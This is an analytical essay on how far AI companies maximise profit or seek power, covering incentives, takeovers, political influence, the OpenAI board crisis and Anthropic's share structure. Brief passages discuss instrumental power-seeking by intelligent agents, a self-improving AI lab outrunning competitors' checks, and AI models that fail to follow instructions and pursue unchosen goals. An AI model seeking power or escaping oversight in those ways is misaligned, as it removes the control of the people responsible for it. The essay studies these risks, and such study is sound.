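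Executives sometimes claim that the law leaves them no choice but to maximize profit, as Martin Shkreli did after his company, Turing, raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold. The economists Hart and Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that he could have refused to raise the price on the grounds that the damage to Turing's reputation would be disastrous, as it proved to be. An AI company's directors could similarly defend a delay by citing the risk of lawsuits, lost customer trust or harsher regulation. Directors of a public benefit corporation have even more discretion. The law therefore explains why directors give financial reasons much better than it explains what they decide.

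### Dependence on investors

A company that spends more than it earns depends on investors, who can refuse to fund it if they doubt they will profit. This pressure is strong at OpenAI, which spends far more than it earns, and at Anthropic, whose computing bills for the coming year roughly equal a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Both would struggle to pay their bills if investors expected them to withhold their best models for years. Google's parent and Meta can draw on large advertising businesses, so their investors have less of this influence.

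Investors pay for expected profits that may be many years away, which weakens the pressure on a company to earn anything now. They also do not always get control in return. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) traces the rise of founder-controlled public companies partly to private venture funding, which lets young companies grow before they need the stock market. Google's 2004 listing showed that the public would buy shares in a company whose founders kept most of the votes.

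Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown did not stop Anthropic from raising capital in its share offering. Investors may have doubted that a slowdown would happen, or expected that one that also bound competitors would do Anthropic little harm. The sale is no evidence of how investors would treat a company that stopped development on its own.

### Shares, options and a risky launch

Large companies usually pay their top managers partly in shares or options to reduce the principal–agent problem, the gap between what owners want and what the managers they hire do. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. The holder gains the difference if the share rises above that price, and doesn't have to use the option if it falls.

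Suppose a chief executive must decide whether to launch an AI model now or delay it for more testing. If she delays, each share will be worth $100. If she launches, each share is equally likely to be worth $140 or $40. She has a million options to buy shares at $100, which expire soon after the decision.

| | Delay | Launch succeeds | Launch fails | Launch, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $100 | $140 | $40 | $90 |
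| One option | $0 | $40 | $0 | $20 |

Launching costs the owners $10 a share on average but is worth $20 million to her, because she gains if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. If she held a million ordinary shares instead, launching would cost her $10 million on average, so she would want the same thing as the owners.

Ordinary shares don't solve the problem when the losses fall on outsiders. Suppose now that a successful launch makes each share worth $210, while an equally likely failure bankrupts the company and injures people it cannot compensate. A share is worth $105 on average after a launch and $100 after a delay. Because limited liability keeps those values the same however many people the failure injures, a manager who served her shareholders perfectly would launch.

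There is good evidence that managers respond to such incentives. Many companies fix option grants for several years at a time, so the number of new options jumps on dates largely unrelated to how the business is doing. In a 2017 study, Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend used these jumps to separate the effect of options from other influences. They found that a 10% increase in newly granted options raised the volatility of the company's share price by 2.8% to 4.2%, mostly because the company borrowed more. This supports the first half of the example, that options encourage risk, but borrowing more is a very different kind of risk from releasing an unsafe product.

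Pay probably matters less to founders who already own large stakes. Musk owned about a fifth of Tesla when the board made his 2018 pay award, so he stood to gain a lot from a higher share price even without it. The award was worth $56 billion when a court cancelled it, according to Mondaq, and the Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025.

### Takeovers

If managers leave profits unearned, an outsider can buy the company and collect them. Hart and Zingales show that this can happen even when most shareholders would rather forgo the money. They imagine a company that can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. As long as investors expect it to stay clean, the whole company is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for it, and announces that once he has a majority he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at a price that values the company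 at $110. Each small shareholder knows that her own choice will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she sells at the higher price. The bidder makes $30 and the company starts to pollute.

Nobody has a financial reason to buy the polluting company and clean it up, because they would have to pay $150 for a business that would then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales call this tendency an "amoral drift". They say it has weakened in the United States because Delaware law now makes such two-price offers very difficult and poison pills in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote.

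Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied what managers do when the pressure to make a profit eases. American states passed laws against hostile takeovers at different times during the 1980s, so the two economists could compare protected firms with unprotected ones. In 2003 they reported that protected managers paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and that productivity and profitability fell. With less pressure to make money, these managers mostly seem to have chosen a quieter life. AI executives given the same freedom would not necessarily use it for safety.

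Many of them do have this protection. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.6% of Meta's shares but has majority control because his shares carry ten votes each (Laster 2024, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*), so no hostile bidder can outvote him. Founders can find this protection harder to secure after a company goes public. A Delaware court has blocked a share restructuring at the internet company Cloudflare that would have preserved its founders' control (Law360, *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*). Cloudflare may seek immediate review, and a dispute over Meta's plan for nonvoting shares goes to a hearing in January (Law360, *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*).

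### What shareholders want besides money

The polluting company also shows how market value can differ from shareholders' welfare. A higher share price makes shareholders richer, but most of them care about other things too. In Hart and Zingales's model, each shareholder puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on harm to others when she feels responsible for it. She votes for the clean method if its profit is higher than the dirty method's profit minus λ times the damage. With the figures above, this means 100 > 150 − 60λ, or λ > 5/6. If most shareholders feel that strongly, a board that chooses pollution raises the company's value but acts against its owners' wishes.

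Milton Friedman argued in a famous 1970 article that companies should make money within the rules of society and leave individuals to spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since a shareholder can give away a dividend as easily as the company can. They reject it when the harm and the profit come from the same act and no individual can undo the harm at a similar cost. In their example, a Walmart shareholder might do less good by donating her profit from high-capacity gun magazines to gun control than the company would by not selling them. A dangerous AI release would be an even clearer case, because no shareholder could reverse it with her dividend.

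They concede that managers might use ethical language to cover self-interest, and propose shareholder votes as a partial safeguard. Such votes would reveal little about most founder-controlled companies, where the founder's λ decides the outcome. Some investors act as the theory suggests. Hart and Zingales, in *The New Corporate Governance*, describe a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including demands that may lower a company's market value.

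A shareholder who cares only about money may still lose when one of her companies maximises its own value. The engineer and AI researcher Eric Drexler points out that an investor who holds shares in two competitors loses if one gains a little by destroying the other. Suppose she owns 1% of each, and the first company adds $10 billion to its own value by wiping out $30 billion of the second's. She gains $100 million on the first but loses $300 million on the second, which leaves her $200 million poorer.

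James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued over this kind of conflict. Institutions, most of them widely diversified, owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in 2023, so he argued that directors had a legal duty to consider what their decisions cost the whole economy. The judge, Laster, dismissed the case and held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. A company may write a different duty into its charter.

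The CLS Blue Sky Blog article agrees with the result but argues that boards may still consider diversified investors' interests, and often do. It adds that these investors tend to encourage each company to take more risk, because one firm's failure does them little harm if others succeed. This reasoning works for ordinary business failures, but an AI accident that damaged the entire economy would hit all of an investor's holdings at once, which gives diversified owners a financial reason to prefer caution about that risk.

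### Survival of the profitable

Competition might make firms behave like profit maximisers even if nobody inside them was trying to maximise profit. Armen Alchian made the classic version of this argument in 1950. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer who knew where the stations were could predict which road would still have traffic later, although no driver had chosen it for its petrol. Similarly, an economist can predict what surviving firms will look like without assuming that their managers calculated correctly. Alchian noted that survival requires positive profits, not the highest possible ones.

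In 1953 Friedman drew a stronger conclusion, that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit. He argued that firms whose behaviour happens to be close to profit maximisation will prosper and expand, while the others will lose resources and can survive only with money from outside. This argument is the main defence of the as-if model.

Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that competitive selection need not produce firms that maximise profit. The most profitable firm may not grow. If one firm earns 10% a year on its capital and pays all of it to its owners, while another earns 8% and reinvests everything, the second will more than double in size in ten years and the first will not grow. Competition also selects only among the habits that firms already have, which may not include the best possible one. And a habit that was once profitable can become ruinous when conditions change, by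 which time the firms that follow it may dominate the industry.

Winter's objections apply especially to AI, where products and costs change within months. Selection has also had little time to work. Several of the leading companies have relied on outside money, which Friedman named as the exception to his rule, so their survival has depended on how much profit investors expect them to make in the future. Competition may still favour companies that build quickly, but speed leads to profit only if the first company to build a model can also make money from it.

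### Profits that firms miss

Grocery prices are one of the clearest tests of whether firms maximise profit. Shoppers are much less sensitive to price in some neighbourhoods than in others, so a chain could earn more by charging more where they are less sensitive. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, used sales records from 73 chains to estimate how customers at each store respond to prices, and calculated the most profitable prices for that store. Most chains charged nearly the same everywhere. The median chain earned an estimated $16 million a year less than it would have at the most profitable prices.

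That figure may overstate the mistake. If customers resent paying more than people across town, uniform prices could protect the brand and be worth more in the long run than the estimate allows. Uniform prices could also reduce competition by stopping rival chains from undercutting each other town by town. But DellaVigna and Gentzkow give managerial inertia as a leading explanation. They also found that differences in average prices between chains were broadly what profit maximisation would predict, which suggests that the chains got their overall price level about right but neglected local adjustments.

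An experiment in India found larger losses. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management advice to a randomly chosen group of textile plants and reported in 2013 that the advice raised productivity by 17% within a year. Many owners had not heard of the methods or didn't believe they would work, and weak competition had allowed their firms to survive without them. The owners had not been sacrificing profit for some other goal.

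### Which decisions the profit model predicts well

The profit model works best for decisions that a firm makes often and whose results soon show up in its accounts. Managers can then correct their errors, and firms whose managers don't will lose business to competitors. These decisions include how a cloud company divides scarce chips among its customers and whether a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users carries advertising. The model also predicts the direction of a change more reliably than the exact choice. When chips become cheaper, AI companies will probably buy more of them, even if no company buys exactly the most profitable number.

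A decision to pause AI development has almost none of these features. A company can't try it repeatedly and compare the results. Its effect on V depends on what competitors do, on laws that don't yet exist, and on the probability of an accident, which nobody knows how to estimate. Two boards that both want to maximize V could reach opposite decisions because they disagree about the danger. Where founders control the votes, their beliefs and personal aims matter more than any pressure from shareholders.

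Profit still limits how long a pause can last. A company whose computing bills for the coming year are about as large as its revenue cannot stop selling for a year unless investors agree to cover the loss, whatever its directors believe about the danger. A delay of a few weeks costs much less, and a board might choose one because it fears an accident or because it wants to avoid an expensive recall.

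## Whether firms seek power, and how far they resemble power-seeking machines

Many people who distrust AI companies suspect them of wanting power as well as profit. Power is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and a company can have it in three forms.

a. Market power is the ability to charge more than competition would normally allow.

b. Political power is influence over what governments decide, gained through lobbying, donations, personal access or the prospect of later jobs for officials.

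c. Structural power comes from governments' need for private investment. A company can have it without asking for anything.

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described structural power in 1977 as the "privileged position" of business. Companies decide where to build, whom to hire and when to stop investing. Politicians depend on voters who need jobs, so they hesitate to do anything that might discourage investment. As Farrell and Newman explain in Duck of Minerva's *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, this gives firms influence beyond the money they put into politics. Lindblom did not think business always won. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business*, the two sides bargain because governments control policy and have a legitimacy that companies lack.

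A company's structural power depends on how easily it can take its business elsewhere. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke used this to explain why the United States rescued its banks on much less generous terms than Britain did in the financial crisis. Good Authority reports that American banks relied heavily on their home market, whereas British banks could more easily threaten to leave. Business sometimes loses even on taxes, and Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* describes wide variation in how well companies there have blocked tax increases.

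AI companies have structural power because they invest so much. Even if no company lobbied against a compulsory slowdown, a government considering one would have to weigh the effect on construction work and chip orders. The companies' leverage is greatest before they build, since a finished data centre cannot move. But a company may have this power without having sought it, so evidence that it seeks power has to come from what it does to gain or keep influence.

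### How money and political power feed each other

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, argues that market power and political power can reinforce each other. He calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. It has four steps:

1. A company gains an advantage over its competitors, often through a good idea, and earns unusually high profits. Zingales sees little harm in this if the advantage is temporary. The video rental chain Blockbuster had a huge advantage in its network of shops until people could rent films over the internet.

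2. The advantage makes the company more effective in politics. An official who hopes for a job in business later will pay more attention to a company that is likely to survive. At the height of the financial crisis, Zingales notes, job offers from Citigroup were not very credible because the bank might have failed, while JPMorgan Chase looked reliable.

3. The company also has more to lose. A democratic government can justify taking over a monopoly on the grounds that it distorts the market, so firms with market power fear this most, as ProMarket explains in its account of the theory.

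4. The company uses its influence to obtain rules that keep competitors out. Its profits grow, and it has still more reason and more ability to influence the government.

Zingales's clearest example is the East India Company, which received a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the new firm to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and regained its monopoly. It kept at least part of that monopoly for 233 years by lobbying and paying bribes.

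The modern evidence is less direct. Zingales cites a study by Thomas Lambert, which found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied. Banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways that also affect enforcement, and the study covers only one step of the loop.

Companies also spend surprisingly little on lobbying. In 2014, Google spent 0.02% of its revenue on it. Zingales suggests companies need little money because the public is poorly organised to oppose them, and because officials know they could lose a later career by offending business. He may be right, but if both low and high spending count as signs of power, spending can't be used to test the theory. He proposes looking at results instead, such as the repeated extension of copyright when Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to expire. This is a better test, though a law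 that benefits a company can have many causes besides the company's influence.

AIER, an American free-market research institute, objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility of governments taking effective control of companies. That is not quite fair, since he describes regimes such as Suharto's Indonesia, where political power brought economic power. But his loop does start with the company, and a government that depended on AI for its defence might want to direct the companies that supply that AI.

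Zingales names five conditions outside the market that affect how far the loop can go: the main source of political power, the state of the media, the independence of prosecutors and judges, the rules on campaign finance, and the dominant ideology. The United States has weakened the loop once before. In 1907 the Tillman Act barred companies from giving money directly to federal candidates, and in 1914 the Clayton Act made competition law easier to enforce. New Deal laws later separated investment banks from commercial banks and broke up pyramids of holding companies, and the government began to prosecute monopolies aggressively. Competition also limits the loop, because companies with opposing interests lobby against one another.

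He also lists four features that make a single company politically influential:

- It is likely to last, so officials can believe its promises.

- It employs many of the people who have a particular skill.

- It can present its own interest as part of a noble cause, as the mortgage company Fannie Mae did with home ownership.

- It has a large presence in society through jobs, data, advertising, media or research funding.

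The leading AI companies have most of these features. They employ many of the relatively few people who can build frontier models, and they present their work as a route to medical cures or as a way to keep a dangerous technology in careful hands. It is less certain how long they will last, especially those that lose money. Their leaders may also sincerely believe in the cause they promote. Fannie Mae's managers may have believed in home ownership, and promoting it would have helped their company whether or not they did. Zingales's theory therefore helps predict which companies will have influence, but is little help in judging whether their leaders are sincere.

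### Power as a means to almost any end

A company could also seek power without valuing it for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something sought because it helps with almost any further aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that very different intelligent agents would therefore pursue many of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The argument has four premises:

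a. The agent has an aim that it cannot fully achieve with what it has.

b. More money, more influence or a longer life would improve its chances, almost whatever the aim is.

c. The agent understands this and can act on it.

d. These things would help its aim more than the effort of getting them would set it back.

If all four are true, the agent will seek power. An AI company that wants only profit and one that wants only to make AI safe will both want more chips, the best researchers and policymakers' attention in Washington. Anthropic's share sale fits either aim, so watching a company gather power tells us little about what it ultimately wants.

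The last premise is the most likely to fail. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a political campaign that raises its chance of leading the market, instead of coming second, by one percentage point. If leading is worth $50 billion and coming second is worth $5 billion, the campaign is worth $450 million on average. If they are worth $20 billion and $18 billion, the campaign is worth only $20 million, and a company that wanted profit would not run it. Zingales makes a similar comparison with athletes, who have more reason to take drugs if the winner's prize is far larger than the runner-up's. A company should therefore seek power more in markets where leading is worth far more than coming second, and a winner-take-all market for AI would give it a strong reason to do so.

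### What firms do with power they could keep

A company that wanted as much power as possible would hold on to its cash. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that "shareholder value" really means the company's assets and therefore its power. If too many shareholders cashed out, he says, the company's existence would be in danger, so one of its main survival goals is to persuade them to leave their money in.

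Yet the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, have recently paid out well over $1 trillion a year in dividends and share buybacks. In 1986 Michael Jensen explained such payouts by arguing that managers often want to keep spare cash and expand, because a larger company gives them more power and usually higher pay, but investors restrain them. Debt payments and the threat of a takeover force managers to give the cash up.

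Companies also break themselves up. General Electric's chief executive visited the White House 22 times during Barack Obama's presidency, by Zingales's count, but by April 2024 the company had split into three. xAI gave up its independence when SpaceX bought it. Anthropic accepted a limit when it gave a trust the right to elect most of its board. Such a limit may win the confidence of customers or staff, so accepting it does not prove that a company has no interest in power. But these cases are evidence against the idea that companies hold on to every form of power they have.

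Founders may want power that brings other shareholders nothing. Henry Ford ran for the US Senate in 1918, and winning would have done little to raise dividends for shareholders such as the Dodge brothers. In January 2024 Elon Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes. He may have believed that his control would make the technology safer, which is a reason other than profit for wanting power. Jensen's restraints are weakest where founders control the votes, as at Meta, so those firms are more likely to expand without limit.

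People also compete for power inside a company, sometimes at its expense. The essay *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* gives the example of an executive who owns 1% of the shares. If she raises the company's value by 1%, she gains 0.01% of the company's original value. If she instead takes over another executive's 1% stake in a struggle that costs the company 1% of its value, she gains 0.98%, almost a hundred times as much.

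The comparison changes if she can raise her stake only from 1% to 1.1%. If that cost 5% of the company's value, she would gain 0.045% of the original value, slightly less than the 0.05% she would gain by making the company 5% more valuable. The author admits to having no idea which numbers are realistic. Whether executives benefit from such struggles depends partly on whether the board notices and punishes the damage. A company whose executives spend their time on these struggles is less effective at gaining power for itself.

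### The claim that corporations are already runaway machines

Several writers have argued that the machine people fear already exists. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Musk's example of an AI system that is given the task of picking strawberries and keeps getting better at it until it has covered the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies behave the same way, pursuing growth with disregard for everything else. He argued that we have already built machines that lack remorse and insight, and that "we just call them corporations" (quoted in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*). According to Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), he believed that technology executives had imagined a "devil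 in their own image".

Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, made a similar claim that December in a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He joked that people invented artificial intelligence between 1553 and 1844, by which he meant "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations", as quoted in Tim B.'s *Notes from Charles Stross, “Dude, you broke the future,” talk*.

Kuipers had made a more careful case five years earlier. He argued that a company stores knowledge in its documents and its employees' minds, and reasons through its business procedures. Competition removes companies that fail to protect themselves, so those that remain tend to have a drive to survive. He saw Apple's removal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as proof that a large company is a separate agent from even its most powerful member.

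That example shows that Apple was not simply Jobs's instrument. It doesn't show that Apple had goals of its own, because other people, including the chief executive, wanted him out and had the board's support. A founder who holds most of the votes could not be forced out this way.

The survival drive is also weaker than Kuipers suggests, as one of his own legal examples shows. In *Revlon* (1986), Delaware's Supreme Court held that once a company's sale is inevitable, its directors must get shareholders the highest price. They may not accept less to preserve the company as it is. An agent that cared above all about its own survival would be very unlikely to leave its fate to directors with that duty.

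Kuipers agrees with Chiang that companies have no conscience, because they can't feel shame or guilt. But he disagrees that they must always put profit first, because the law gives directors so much discretion. He also thought that the danger from intelligent robots was very small and that companies were the more pressing concern.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that companies' resemblance to a dangerous machine does not show that the machine could never exist. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars because both depend on the same physical process, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion power plants and that people will therefore never build one.

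Alexander's reply defeats the inference but leaves open whether Chiang was right about companies. Chiang later said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. That claim depends less on the resemblance. Companies could misuse AI systems that work as intended or lose control of ones that don't, and neither danger makes the other less likely.

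### What a company does better than a person

A superintelligence would be much better than any human at almost every kind of thinking. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, examines whether companies have the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous. Whether a company has a given ability depends on whether many people can divide the work.

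| Ability | Company compared with one person | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Work that divides among many people | Far better | Boeing's best airliner is far superior to anything one of its engineers could design alone |
| Work that does not divide | About as good as its best member | In 2010 a company of Microsoft's size would have played the board game Go about as well as its strongest player |
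| Speed of thought | No faster | Adding people does not make each one think faster |
| Choosing a strategy | Often worse than its best employee | There is no known way to combine many people's strategic judgment reliably |
| Improving how it thinks | Very limited | It cannot redesign the minds of its staff |

In a similar example from chess, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, won a 1999 game against thousands of people who voted on each move.

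If Arbital is right, an AI company is much better at building models than at deciding what to do with them. Thousands of engineers can divide the work of building a model, but deciding whether it is safe to release depends more on a few people's judgment, and adding people helps less. A company may therefore build something that no individual could, yet judge its dangers no better than its wisest director would, or worse if the board votes badly.

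Arbital also doubts that companies are as single-minded as Chiang suggests. Some, such as tobacco companies, have behaved ruthlessly toward outsiders, but even these consist of people who would object to being killed for the company's sake. Employees also have their own reasons to obey the law. A company might profit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the employees who arranged it would risk prison and receive only part of the benefit. Companies also face governments, competitors and trading partners at least as capable as they are, whereas a superintelligence might soon be able to ignore all of them.

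### Agents made of people and agents made of circuits

Whether a company and an AI system are the same kind of thing is a separate question from how their abilities compare. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that they are the same in one respect, since both can be agents in the sense that he and Pettit illustrated with the bottle robot. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronic circuits.

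He argues that if social scientists can't make sense of a firm's behaviour without describing it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to think it is one. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit economists' model of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does. Both points depend on how well the model predicts what firms do, and the evidence on missed profits is mixed.

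List does not claim that companies are superintelligent, and his parallel doesn't support that idea, since even the harmless bottle robot counts as an agent. He also notes that a company is made up of its members and can't do anything unless some of them act, whereas people only design an AI system and start it. Once it is running, it may need little or no human help.

List's main concern is responsibility. Almost 200 people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987. An inquiry found that the company had terrible safety procedures, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List calls this a responsibility gap, and he expects AI systems to create more of them. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can reason morally or somebody has agreed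 to accept liability. Such an agreement would help victims only if the person or company accepting liability could pay.

### What changes if machines do more of the work

Most of the differences between companies and dangerous machines exist because companies are made of people, so those differences would shrink at different rates if AI systems took over more of a company's work.

Employees can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist about it. A company that replaces employees with AI has fewer people who might do so. AI systems can refuse too, but the company that trains a model has more influence over what it will refuse than any employer has over its employees' consciences. Fear of prison would also restrain the company less, unless the law made the remaining people responsible for what the AI systems did.

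Companies grow slowly because they have to find and train people, who then spend much of their time explaining things to one another. But a company can start another copy of an AI model as soon as it has the chips. AI also changes Arbital's limit, which is that a company can do work that can't be divided only as well as its best employee. With AI, it can do that work as well as its best model. Go programs have beaten the strongest human players since 2016. Models may take longer to surpass people at corporate strategy, since a company can't practise by playing millions of games against itself. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, as do company directors who all think alike.

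A company would still depend on the law, because it needs courts to protect its ownership of its chips and enforce its contracts. But AI could give it cheaper lawyers and lobbyists, and so strengthen Zingales's loop. The effect on structural power is harder to predict. Lindblom's argument relies on politicians' fear that companies will cut jobs, and a company with few employees has few jobs to cut. A government that used the company's models to run its offices, though, would have a new reason to keep the company satisfied.

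Kuipers imagined a company, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. It would still need customers, who could restrain it by taking their business elsewhere if it had competitors. But some of those customers might also be automated companies.

Competition between AI developers might weaken. Arbital describes how a developer two months ahead of its nearest rival could extend that lead enormously if its system began to improve itself at machine speed. Amodei attributes much of the industry's recent acceleration to models that help build their successors. The leading companies may stay roughly level if they all get similar help, but if one gets much more, its competitors may no longer be able to hold it in check.

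AI could also make companies more united. Models that reliably followed the directors' instructions would end much of the bargaining between departments that Cyert and March described. The company would then be closer to Pettit's example of one powerful individual with many helpers, and its goals would be those of the people who controlled it. If the models did not reliably follow instructions, the company might pursue goals that neither its directors nor its shareholders had chosen, which would make Chiang's comparison literally true.

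## Who controls the goals of AI companies

Slowing an AI company down from inside requires someone with the authority to order it and enough support for the order to last. Company law and each company's charter determine who has the authority. The support has to come from those the company can't operate without, including investors, suppliers of computing power and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted a legal form meant to let their directors pursue more than profit, and both have placed another body above the board.

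### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. The law requires their directors to balance profit against other interests but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. The companies must report to their shareholders every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check these reports.

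Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Someone injured by one of Anthropic's models could bring an ordinary claim for damages, but could not sue to make the directors weigh the public's interests properly.

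Shareholders who qualify to sue will usually lose, because the statute protects directors much as the business judgment rule does, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. If testers found that a new model helps people attack power grids, and the board delayed it for six months at a cost of $10 billion, the directors would be protected. They would probably also be protected if they read the same test results and released the model on time, as long as they sincerely judged that hospitals needed it and that customers could guard against attacks. The law therefore does much more to permit restraint than to require it.

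Unlike craigslist's directors, directors of a public benefit corporation can safely admit that they do not want more profit, as long as they have balanced the other interests. But a company's controllers can also give up this status. Musk's xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada until it dropped the status in 2024, and CNBC reported the change only the following year.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the public benefit corporation form allows directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. Shareholders can normally replace directors who they think give those interests too much weight, so the real source of control is the power to choose directors.

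### OpenAI and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk, one of its founders, gave $38 million and proposed in early 2018 to take control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), his co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever refused.

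In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a company that could take money from outside investors but capped their returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had no duty to increase profits for investors.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, because in their view he had not been consistently candid with them. They needed nobody's permission. But three groups without a vote wanted him back, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts:

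- Microsoft, the main investor, supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. It offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who followed him.

- More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many held valuable equity, and they had been about to sell some of it at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion.

- Venture capital investors, who stood to lose much of their money if the staff left, pressed the board to reverse its decision.

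Altman returned after five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

The board had the authority to remove Altman but lacked the leverage to run the company without him. The New York Times reported that director Helen Toner told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. She may have been right about the charter, but a board can use the threat of letting its company be destroyed only if it is prepared to carry it out. Destroying OpenAI would have sent most of its researchers to Microsoft, where they could have continued their work without the nonprofit's oversight.

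Under French's account of corporate intention, the dismissal was OpenAI's own act because the right people decided it through the right procedure. But predictions of OpenAI's conduct based on its organisation chart would have proved wrong within a week.

The crisis is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board ordered a slowdown. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in 2024 that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The old board had also explained very little to its staff, and employees might accept a delay more readily if directors told them what danger they had found. It is also unclear how many of those who signed were protecting their equity, since some may have admired Altman or thought the board incompetent.

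### OpenAI since the October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI abolished the profit cap in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI has since issued more shares, which will have diluted these stakes.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

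a. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

b. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.

c. A safety and security committee of the foundation can require safeguards, and can go as far as halting the release of a model. Its chair may observe the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board.

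d. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.

e. The company must give the attorneys general notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The safety rule is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law because it excludes money from consideration. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. A director who believes this requires staying ahead of less careful rivals could follow the rule and still vote against every delay. The committee's express power to halt releases also does not cover training or internal use, so OpenAI might withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one.

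The foundation's independence matters even more. When the deal closed, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so dismissing that board would mostly have meant removing themselves from it.

A stock market listing could strain these conditions. OpenAI filed confidentially in June and may list as early as next year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

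Musk went to court to undo the recapitalisation and restore OpenAI's earlier structure. He also sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk promised to appeal. He is right that the verdict left open whether OpenAI had broken its charitable purpose. OpenAI called him a competitor trying to sabotage it, and his own bid for control in 2018 makes it harder to see him as a neutral guardian of the charity. His company xAI is also appealing against the dismissal of a separate case accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

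### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. It amended the document on 2 November, mainly to add missing financial figures, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Anthropic has five classes of shares, while most companies with a controlling founder have two or three. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
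|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
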